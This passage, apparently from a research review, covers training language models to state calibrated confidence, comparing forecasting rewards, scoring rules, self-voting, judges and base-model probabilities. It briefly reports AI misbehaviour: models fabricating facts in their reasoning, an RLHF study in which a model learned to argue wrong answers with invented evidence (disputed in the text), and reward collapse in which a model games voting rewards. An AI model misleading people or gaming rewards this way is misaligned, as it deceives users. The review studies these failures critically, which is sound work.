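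Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead took the numbers from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it answers. They replaced the stated confidence in the model's own replies to trivia questions with the classifier's score, then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited replies. On three other sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Transfer was stronger than in the experiments above, but the tasks were much more similar. Xi and colleagues kept to factual questions partly because Jang and colleagues had earlier found that calibration did not carry over between families of tasks.

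They also labeled every reply to a question with the average score for that question, which lowered the ECE on the other sets slightly further, to 0.099. Like the small revisions in Finlay and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that these models mostly learn to report how hard a question is for them, and much less whether a particular answer is sound.

### Learning certainty from a teacher with the answers

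A trainer can also teach overconfidence by accident. In on-policy distillation, a model writes a reply, and a second copy of the model, which can see a worked solution or other help, supplies the probabilities the first copy should have given each word. Suppose the model solves 30% of some type of problem unaided, while the copy that sees the solution solves 95% and states 95% confidence. The first copy learns to state 95% confidence too, although it won't have the solution when a user asks.

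Zhang and colleagues found that two such methods raised average confidence in all eight of their comparisons. With one method, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%. But accuracy rose more than confidence in all eight cases, so the gap between them narrowed, from 59 points to 48 in the science example. These figures do not support their description of the change as worsening overconfidence. The tool tasks provide better evidence of harm, because Qwen3-8B came to state almost the same confidence for every answer. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%.

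The proposed remedy replaces the teacher's confidence with the share of the model's own unaided attempts that succeed. A model trained this way on tool use alone had an ECE of 0.36 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.60 for ordinary distillation. The improvement carried over to a very different domain, though 0.36 is still a large error.

The lesson applies to Fermi problems with worked solutions, such as the school water question, because whoever wrote them chose the inputs and knew the total. To avoid teaching the model the writer's certainty, a trainer could keep the solution's steps and add a range based on how far off the model's own attempts usually are.

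### From ratings to choices and refusals

Steyvers and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1-mini to rate single answers did not help it choose the surer of two, and that training it on choices did not improve its ratings of single answers on the unseen subjects. If the model had a single sense of its own reliability, training on one task should have helped with the other. Kelly and Mandel's analysts likewise showed no sign that progress in one format went with progress in the other.

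Training on both tasks at once improved the ratings, as the table above shows. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model towards a partly shared internal representation of uncertainty, but they did not examine its internals. A simpler explanation is that the two tasks complement each other. Comparisons teach the model which of two questions is less certain, regardless of how accurate answers with a given level of agreement are in each subject. The additional examples may also have helped.

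The benefit for choices is less certain. When choices were scored by agreement among the model's answers, joint training raised the score on the unseen subjects from 0.67 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. When they were scored by which question the model got right, joint training gave 0.58 on misconceptions, 0.78 on medicine and 0.73 on law, compared with 0.56, 0.80 and 0.66 after training on choices alone. With Llama 3.1 (70B), a larger open model, joint training improved the ratings but lowered the score for choices from 0.69 to 0.66. Practising several formats is a sensible precaution, but results from two models are not enough to establish that it produces a general skill.

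*Beyond Binary Rewards* includes a small test of whether learning when to abstain helps a model state its confidence as a number. The researchers trained a model on HotpotQA with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told it never to abstain and asked for a numerical confidence. On the six unseen tests, its ECE was 0.35 and its AUROC 0.59, against 0.40 and 0.54 for the untrained model. These are small improvements, far smaller than those from training the model to state numerical confidence directly.

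### Doubt in words

Few readers ask a model for a probability after every claim, so the harder test is whether the model's wording shows its doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes two attempts to train wording directly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model according to how confident it sounded to a second model acting as a listener, and Mielke and colleagues (2022) trained a model to fit its replies to a confidence estimate from a separate classifier. Tan and colleagues mention a method that attaches a confidence to each sentence of a longer reply and scores that confidence by whether the sentence is true. This suits estimation better, since one guess in a chain may be much weaker than the rest, but the model still expresses its doubt as a number.

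The main experiments with calibration rewards and supervised confidence score only numbers or choices. *Beyond Binary Rewards* provides some indirect evidence about the surrounding text. Its model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. The researchers deleted the numbers and trained other models to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small models predicted better from these replies than from those of the model rewarded only for correctness, so the text contained usable information about reliability. A larger model predicted equally well from both, probably because it could judge the solutions for itself. The researchers ran these tests only on the task the model was trained on.

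After changing the confidence in a reply, Xi and colleagues had another model check whether the wording still fitted the number, and kept only replies that it rated fully coherent. This check can be weak. Asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, the model answered York and added that it was "not 100% sure". The right answer is Glasgow. The researchers lowered the confidence from 85 to 66 without changing any other words, and the reply passed the check. If the same wording fits both numbers, training on the numbers is unlikely to change the wording much.

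A model can also express doubt about the wrong claim. In one maths problem, five friends watch films in overlapping groups, and the task is to count the different films. The trained model answered 71 instead of 63 because it assumed that it had already subtracted the films shared by the smaller groups. It gave 60% confidence, which is reasonable for a doubtful answer. But in its analysis, it attributed the doubt to an ambiguity in the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different" and called the overlap calculation reasonable. Someone who followed that analysis would recheck the model's reading of the phrase, which was correct, rather than the overlap calculation, which contained the error.

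The paper's example from SimpleQA is more troubling. The question was who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained on calibration also gave a wrong name, "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but with 25% confidence, and it noted that this was not a well-known figure in the field. The lower confidence is a clear improvement by the measures in this section. But in the same analysis, the model also fabricated a claim that the Oceanography Society's website does "not provide information on the winner", although it could not look at the website.

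## Training on forecasts that are scored later

When a model forecasts an event, it can't already know the outcome, so it has to estimate from partial evidence, as it would in a Fermi problem such as estimating the number of piano tuners in a city. Once the outcome is known, the trainer has the true answer needed to compute a calibration reward.

### From a news story to a reward

A language model's knowledge ends at some date, so a trainer can ask it about later events whose outcomes are already in the news. This avoids waiting for each event to happen, which would make training very slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built 52,183 training questions this way from about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025.

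One model read each article and wrote up to three questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly settle and kept the best remaining ones. The researchers then removed questions with numeric answers, which cut the set from 150,500 to 62,279, and dropped those about events before 2024. About 65% of the answers in the final set are names of people or places. The training therefore included no practice at estimating quantities, which Fermi problems require.

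Information from after the forecast date can leak in through the question or through the news passages given to the forecaster. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them and a text search removed any that still did. Search engines are a risky source of passages because publishers update old pages and later events affect the rankings. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed archive and took passages only from articles published at least a month before the outcome.

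The model's prior knowledge is harder to control. Qwen3, the model family used in the training, has no published knowledge cutoff, so its pretraining data may have included some of the training outcomes. The final test used events from May to August 2025, after Qwen3's release.

If a training question gives away its answer, the model is rewarded for confidence that it won't be able to justify in real use. Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 questions that still contained leaks. It did better after training on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

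During training, the model writes eight replies to each question, each with an answer and a probability. A small judge model compares the answers with the recorded outcome, and training makes replies that score above the average for the eight more likely. One question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. The untrained model chose South Korea with 85% confidence, because an article mentioned a 25% tariff on Samsung phones. That reply scores −0.72 under the correctness-plus-Brier reward. After 400 training steps, the model gave the same answer with 60% confidence (−0.36), and after 800 it chose China, also wrong, with 30% confidence (−0.09).

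### When a guess earns almost nothing

Chandak and colleagues use "Brier score" to mean the correctness-plus-Brier reward. Under this reward, a guess with probability p of being right, given with confidence p, scores p² on average, which is very small when forecasts are hard. At p = 0.1, a guess scores 0.01 on average, and "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the validation questions.

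Chandak and colleagues added a second point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward to p + p², or 0.11 at p = 0.1. "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without lowering the original score. The model therefore made more of the low-confidence guesses that estimation requires.

Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that its score on the Brier-based measure was negative, worse than if it had stated zero confidence in every answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) also report, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, that models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. Practice on uncertain questions is therefore not enough to teach honest confidence if the reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states.

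### Lower confidence or better judgment

The average correctness-plus-Brier score can be split into three parts:

average score = a² + V − M.

Here a is the model's overall accuracy, and M is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. V is the variance of accuracy across those levels, which is zero if the model is right equally often at every level. A model that is equally cautious on every question, always stating confidence a, has M = 0 and V = 0, so it scores a².

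In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions. Accuracy on new questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the average score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Stating 22.4% confidence every time would have scored 0.050. V, the variance in accuracy between confidence levels, must therefore be at least 0.036, which is a standard deviation of at least 19 percentage points. The trained model's confidence levels clearly separated its better forecasts from its worse ones. The untrained model's may have done so to some extent too, but its overconfidence lowered its score and could have hidden this.

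In another run, calibration and discrimination moved in opposite directions. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on forecasts written by a stronger model, Grok-3-mini, and then applied the reward. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than the main model, but its average score was slightly lower. Because *a* was higher and *M* was lower, *V* must have been lower too, so the model's confidence was less useful for picking out the right answers.

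The smaller experiment also tested whether training carried over between two types of forecasting question. Some models trained on open-ended questions, some on yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Manifold, and some on both. The researchers tested the models on open-ended questions and on yes-or-no questions from another forecasting site, Metaculus.

| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions | Yes-or-no forecasts |
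|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training in either format did little to help with the other, even though both require probabilities about news events. The two sets also differed in source and period, so format may not explain the whole result. But the result is similar to Steyvers and colleagues' finding that models needed separate training to rate answers and to choose between questions.

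A consistency test, which needs no answer key, gave mixed results. The model estimates the probabilities of logically related events up to 2028, and its answers are checked for contradictions. One check is whether the probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 100%. In the paper's detailed results, the fully trained model's contradictions across ten kinds of check fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though the paper's summary gives 44% and 19%. On the check involving opposites, contradictions rose by 46% and 37%. A model that had gained a general understanding of probability should have improved there too.

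### From forecasts to ordinary questions

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on the full set of open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. It answered 33% of 302 unseen forecasting questions correctly and had a better Brier-based score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size.

Chandak and colleagues then tested the trained model without news passages on SimpleQA (hard facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), and report better calibration on all three. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, describes these benchmarks as unrelated to the training. This is the most direct evidence that training a model on questions it can't know the answers to makes its stated confidence more accurate on other questions.

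Blanket caution can also improve calibration on SimpleQA. Small models usually start out very overconfident on that benchmark, so almost any training that lowers their confidence will help. In one example, OpenForecaster became less confident in a correct answer. Asked which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would affect, it chose Victoria with 85% confidence before training and 60% after 400 steps. By step 800, it had switched to a wrong answer. One example can't show how common this was. A stronger test would follow Kelly and Mandel's design and also measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

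The benchmarks also change only the subject matter, and the model still attaches a probability to an answer. An earlier abstract, also titled *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, makes the stronger claim that the training reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. The full paper suggests replacing any answer the model gives a probability below 10% with "I do not know". That would protect users, but an outside program would decide when to abstain, rather than the model.

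The text accompanying a forecast can still contain fabrications. One question for OpenForecaster was when New York's election board would certify the Democratic mayoral primary of 24 June 2025. The model's response included a caveat that its articles did not give the date, and a guess of 15 August with 20% confidence. The correct date was 15 July. The response also included an estimate that certification usually takes two to six weeks, which would mean a date between 8 July and 5 August, so the guess fell outside the model's own range. Another passage presented as fact that the board had certified the 2013 primary by 2 July, although New York did not hold that primary until September. The low confidence was appropriate, but the reward did nothing to discourage the invented precedent.

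### Five scoring rules with the same best answer

Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters by training GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions. They followed the procedure of *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which the forecaster sees only evidence from before a cutoff date and a separate resolver decides the outcome from later evidence. In that earlier work, the gains from such training persisted on Metaculus questions, which other people had written.

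Two of the five rules are the Brier and logarithmic scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two belong to the beta family, which weights errors differently across the probability range. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

The scoring rules differ in how much they penalize particular errors. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% was 8 points better than one of 2%, and a forecast of 50% was 8 points better than one of 42%. Under the logarithmic score, the two forecasts in the first pair differ by 1.61 and those in the second by 0.17, about nine times less. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.150 and 0.086, a ratio of less than two. Training with the logarithmic score therefore pushes harder against overconfident forecasts near 0%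 and 100%. These differences matter when training is short. Turtel and colleagues' runs lasted 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through the data.

The table shows results on 965 new questions. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The last three columns estimate how much each source of improvement reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Bias means forecasts that are too high or too low on average, noise means random variation, and information means variation that follows the outcomes.

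| Reward | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

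Every rule improved calibration, but discrimination rose only slightly. Reduced bias accounts for 58% to 78% of the estimated gain, depending on the rule. Only 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of what they learned may be that the events in such questions usually don't happen. That is different from becoming more cautious in general, because lowering a forecast from 30% to 10% makes a bolder prediction of "no". But this lesson would mislead a model on questions where the answer is usually "yes".

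The differences between the rules are less certain, because the table reports one training run for each. When Turtel and colleagues ran the Brier and logarithmic versions three times, both had an average AUROC of 0.740, but average ECE was still lower with the logarithmic score (0.043 compared with 0.066). The Brier models again seemed to extract more information from the news but also to add more noise, which could cancel out when the forecasts are ranked. A user who relies on single forecasts might prefer the less noisy logarithmic model, while one who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier model.

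Turtel and colleagues tested only forecasts, so their results don't show whether any of the rules produces confidence that transfers to other tasks. They prompted the model not to invent facts and to widen its uncertainty when the evidence was thin, but the reward depended only on the final probability.

### A sensible scale without the knowledge to rank

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The researchers gave the models up to 16 results from other experiments. They withheld the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly and scored the estimates against it. The task is much like forecasting, although the hidden result already exists.

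The questions covered the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits. In each field, exactly half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than that. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were too low, so lowering them all further would have worsened their Brier scores.

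Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with proper scores. A classifier, which replaces the model's text output with a single number, was the best at ranking, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. The versions that stated their probabilities in text were better calibrated. Of these, one that reasoned before answering did slightly worse than one that answered immediately, so the gains did not depend on learning to write out a careful assessment of the evidence.

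The researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third to measure transfer. It kept 70.0% of the fully trained version's Brier score performance on drug effects but only 26.3% on genetic variants. Calibration transferred, in that the model still used a sensible range of probabilities in the new field, but discrimination did not, because the model lacked the information to rank hypotheses by how likely they were to be true.

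The same split could occur in estimation. A model might learn from practice that its guesses about unfamiliar quantities are often wrong by a factor of 5. It could then give suitably wide ranges for the numbers of piano tuners, boiler engineers and bicycle mechanics without knowing which of the three estimates was weakest. Its 90% ranges might contain the true value 90% of the time, but a reader couldn't use them to decide which figure to check first.

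Even the transfer of scale could simply reflect the fact that half the hypotheses were true in every field, since a model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would also look well calibrated in the third. The test used only the classifier, so it doesn't show whether probabilities stated in words would also transfer. Igoe and colleagues found that a simple correction fitted to known answers brought an untrained model's calibration close to that of the trained ones, but such a correction can't improve the ranking.

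*Beyond Binary Rewards* found almost the reverse pattern, with better discrimination on unseen tests but calibration barely better than always giving 50% confidence. The two results are compatible. Accuracy in that experiment varied so widely between tests that no single confidence scale could fit them all, but the model could use some general knowledge to rank its answers. In specialised biology, the proportion of true hypotheses stayed the same, but ranking them required different knowledge. A test of estimation training should therefore vary both the difficulty of the questions and the model's familiarity with the subject.

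### Rewards for numeric forecasts

Chandak and colleagues removed numeric answers, which avoids having to decide whether a nearly correct number counts as right. Several methods from 2026 address this problem with CRPS, a score for whole distributions that gives credit for being close.

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a modified program will run by assigning probabilities to eight ordered bins. One of its rewards gives a point for choosing the correct bin and adds 1 − CRPS. If the correct bin is the fourth, putting all the probability on the fifth gives a CRPS of 1/7, and putting it all on the eighth gives 4/7. The Brier score would be the same for both. The same reward could score Fermi estimates if there were one bin for each power of ten.

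*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has the model answer the same question several times and scores the set of answers as its forecast, so the model never states a distribution. The reward is higher when the answers are closer to the true value. It is also higher when they are more spread out, which discourages the model from repeating a single guess. Each answer's reward depends on how much worse the set would score without it.

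Suppose the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Under the standard formula, their CRPS is 0.89. Without the 8 it would rise to 1.25, so the 8 earns a positive reward even though it is the furthest from the truth. It is the only answer that allows for a true value above 4. Rewarding such answers could help with the problem Fortuna and Bertalanič found, that a model's repeated Fermi estimates agree with each other far more closely than with the truth. But someone who asks only once would still see a single number with no indication of uncertainty.

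Training models to produce distributions can also make them worse at other tasks. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to make their random choices follow specified probabilities. The average score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, hardly changed, from 0.498 to 0.503 or 0.495 depending on the version of training. The average score on school maths fell from 0.494 to 0.321 or 0.414 under strict marking. The models weren't being trained to forecast, but a similar loss would be serious for Fermi problems, which need arithmetic as well as sensible ranges.

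*Introducing FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores models' confidence on yes-or-no questions, the timing of events and estimates of quantities. Training a model on the first two kinds of question and testing it on the third could help show whether forecasting practice carries over to quantities.

For some quantities, only a limit ever becomes known. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) offers a way to train on such limits. For example, the official count of 350 instrument repairers and tuners in Chicago could serve as an upper limit on the number of piano tuners there who are employees. A model trained only on upper limits like this could satisfy them by answering 3, so the trainer would still need other questions with exact answers.

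## Training when nobody has the answer

A trainer can score a forecast once the outcome is known. The piano tuner question may never get an answer, so training on it requires rewarding something other than correctness. The main substitutes are agreement among the model's own answers, a judge's opinion, the probabilities of an earlier version of the model, and consistency between related answers. The experiments below mostly use maths and factual questions. The researchers hide some or all of the answers during training, then use them to check what the model learned from the substitute.

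### Agreement among the model's own answers

The simplest substitute for a known answer is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and the trainer treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every reply that matches it. A model that always says "137 tuners" therefore gets the full reward, while one whose answers vary between 80 and 200 because it is unsure gets very little.

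Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on maths in three ways: with true answers, with all the majority-vote labels, and with only the correct majority-vote labels. With all the majority-vote labels, performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the fall, because each wrong majority made the same error more common in the next round. Removing the wrong labels, which requires an answer key, kept training stable, so those labels were the main cause of the collapse.

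Collecting more votes doesn't help when the majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers, where each reply is right with probability ρ. They prove that the chance of m votes producing a different winner from the model's most likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

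This shrinks quickly as m grows, whether or not the most likely answer is true. If ρ is 0.6, the majority of 9 votes is right 73% of the time, and the majority of 99 votes is right 98% of the time. If ρ is 0.4, those figures are 27% and 2%. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a trainer generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information. Their training method therefore deals only with close votes, which another sample might reverse.

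*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, which makes hard questions the riskiest to train on. Its remedy is to give more weight to answers that pass a check. For a Fermi problem, a calculator could check the multiplication but not the guess about how often people tune their pianos.

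Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that their models gave fewer and fewer distinct answers as training went on, until they gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems. This extreme collapse earns the highest possible voting reward, because a model that answers "1" to everything gives the same answer on every attempt.

Their remedy still rewards common answers but lets training directly change only the reasoning, not the words of the final answer. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on nine tests from 29.5 to 43.3, almost as high as training with true answers (43.9). Ordinary majority voting reached 41.4, but only because Ye and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to pick the best point in training before the collapse.

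Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can teach it a lot of maths, because that answer is often already right. This works less well for estimation, because a model's repeated Fermi estimates mostly share the same error. Adding a calibration reward would not help, because the model would learn to state its chance of matching the majority rather than its chance of being right. The chance of matching the majority rises towards 100% as training makes the answers more alike.

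### Judges that prefer certainty

Many companies train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the company trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This requires no answer key, but the assistant learns to predict which replies will score well, so the way the reward model scores expressions of doubt can affect how the assistant expresses it.

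*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model penalised hedging. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added emphasis 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also rejected hedged replies, and they didn't favour emphatic ones. The reward model would probably score "There are 137 piano tuners in Chicago" above an honest range.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias when confidence was stated as a number. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the reply.

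They tried two remedies that need no new correct answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people chose and low confidence on replies that people rejected. The other removes the confidence score from the reply, gets the reward r for what remains, and compares it with the recent average reward r̄. The final reward is

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A better-than-average reply thus earns more if the model was confident, and a worse-than-average reply earns more if it was not.

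Both remedies lowered ECE and raised AUROC compared with ordinary RLHF, on six sets of questions that included school maths, science and common misconceptions. The training prompts came from a general collection, so this is a promising sign that preferences alone can improve calibration on factual questions. However, the formula is not a proper score. Suppose a model thinks its reply has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. Its expected reward rises steadily with its stated confidence, s, so it maximises that reward by reporting 100% instead of 60%. The formula also treats popularity as correctness, which is risky when the raters don't know the answer.

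A judge that doesn't know the answer can't rely on how confident the model sounds. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Some of its questions didn't specify what they referred to. When models answered these anyway, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

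### When neither the model nor the judge can know

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that human feedback can reward persuasion over truth. In one experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained with a general reward model, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model sometimes defended wrong answers with invented evidence.

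Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (pieces of text) of stories that averaged about 5,000, and the reward model received none of the story. When they repeated the experiment with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

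The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the bugs made the task more like the piano tuner question. Neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to answer, so the reward could depend only on how convincing the argument sounded. Missing information doesn't always lead to deception, though. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose.

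### Judges that doubt unfamiliar claims

A reward model also has to score claims that are unfamiliar to it. Kang and colleagues show that its default score for them depends on its training, just as a model's blind guess does. They trained one reward model, based on Llama 2 (7B), on answers from GPT-3.5. Those answers were often correct on topics unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned that unfamiliar claims are often true and greatly overrated them. They trained a second, "conservative" reward model on answers from Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar topics are usually wrong, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

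The share of true facts in biographies was 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard judge, and 64% with the conservative judge. For plot summaries, the standard judge raised the share to 54% and the conservative judge raised it to 80%. Models trained with either judge stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative judge mainly reduced the number of false facts.

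This is a useful defence against fabrication, because a conservative judge would probably give "137 tuners" a low score. But it might give "30 to 480 tuners" a low score too, since that claim is equally unfamiliar. To reward ranges, the judge would need examples of ranges that did and didn't contain the true value. Kang and colleagues also needed true labels to train the judge, though far fewer than they would have needed to score every reply during reinforcement learning.

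### Judges that report how sure they are

Instead of accepting or rejecting each answer, a judge model could give the probability that it is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built such a judge with about 26 billion parameters. They gave it each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results to remove any bias towards the first or last option, and adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then used the judge's probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on maths problems.

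| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Judge with calibrated probabilities | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key without seeing any reference answers. The difference between the two judges could be due to chance, but the calibrated judge had about half the expected calibration error on the answers it scored during training (0.074 compared with 0.141).

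The judge did worse on problems that the small model usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Training a model to state those probabilities as its confidence would make it about 11 points too confident on average. Accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1% after training on these problems with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a gap that could also be due to chance. The judge was also overconfident in graduate-level science and programming, where only about three-quarters of the answers it scored above 0.9 before adjustment were right.

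A capable judge can check the steps in a maths solution, but an estimate of how often people tune their pianos has no such steps, so Fermi problems are probably closer to the cases where this judge failed. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest correcting the judge with about 100 labelled answers from the difficult area, which again requires an answer key.

### The model before it became an assistant

Models often become overconfident when companies turn them into assistants, and the probabilities from the earlier "base" version may still reflect uncertainty better. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to score the assistant's confidence without any labels. It gives the base model the assistant's answer, averages the probabilities the base model assigns to each token, and uses that average as the confidence score. The answer itself doesn't change.

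The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 (8B). The last column shows ECE after temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme using one number fitted to known answers.

| Test | Assistant's token probabilities | Assistant's stated confidence | Base model's probabilities | Correction with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
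| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The base model's probabilities were better calibrated on all five tests, but large errors remained on three of them. Tan, Yang and colleagues also developed a version that needs less computation, which learns to convert the assistant's internal states into the base model's. On average, this version was as well calibrated on new datasets as on those it had learned from, whereas the ECE of temperature scaling was 0.089 higher on the new datasets.

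That comparison makes the label-free method look better than it is. On the four factual tests, the version that needs less compute had an average ECE of about 0.20 on familiar datasets, compared with 0.06 for temperature scaling. Its error stayed the same on new datasets, but it was already high. The published averages suggest that temperature scaling still had slightly lower error on the new datasets, even though its error rose there. The evaluation also didn't include AUROC, so part of the label-free method's gain could come from lowering confidence on every answer.

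A base model's probabilities are one of the few signals that could reward honest ranges without an answer key. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text using the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so if the model doesn't know how many piano tuners there are, it should spread its probability over many numbers. A trainer could read a range from that spread and reward the assistant for stating a similar one. An assistant that claimed to be certain of 137 would score badly, because the base model would give that exact figure a low probability.

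The trainer would have to look at the probability of the number alone. Suppose "There are 137 piano tuners in Chicago" has eight tokens, and the base model gives the number a probability of 0.02 and every other token 0.95. The average is 0.83, so the invented figure would appear quite reliable. Tan, Yang and colleagues have not tested long answers or complex reasoning, where this problem could be worse.

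A base model's probabilities also reflect what people write, even when it is false. If many texts repeat the same wrong figure, the model can assign that figure a high probability. The piano tuner problem appears in so many lessons that a model may reproduce a standard answer without having learned anything about the actual number of tuners.

### Estimates that fit together and are all wrong

Another option is to ask the model related questions and penalise contradictions between its answers. For example, the number of tunings per year should equal the number of tuners times the number each one does in a year. The "true" values in the table below are invented for illustration.

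| Quantity in metropolitan Chicago | Model's estimate | Supposed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Pianos | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Years between tunings | 2 | 4 |
| Tunings a year | 90,000 | 15,000 |
| Tunings a year per tuner | 750 | 750 |
| Tuners | 120 | 20 |

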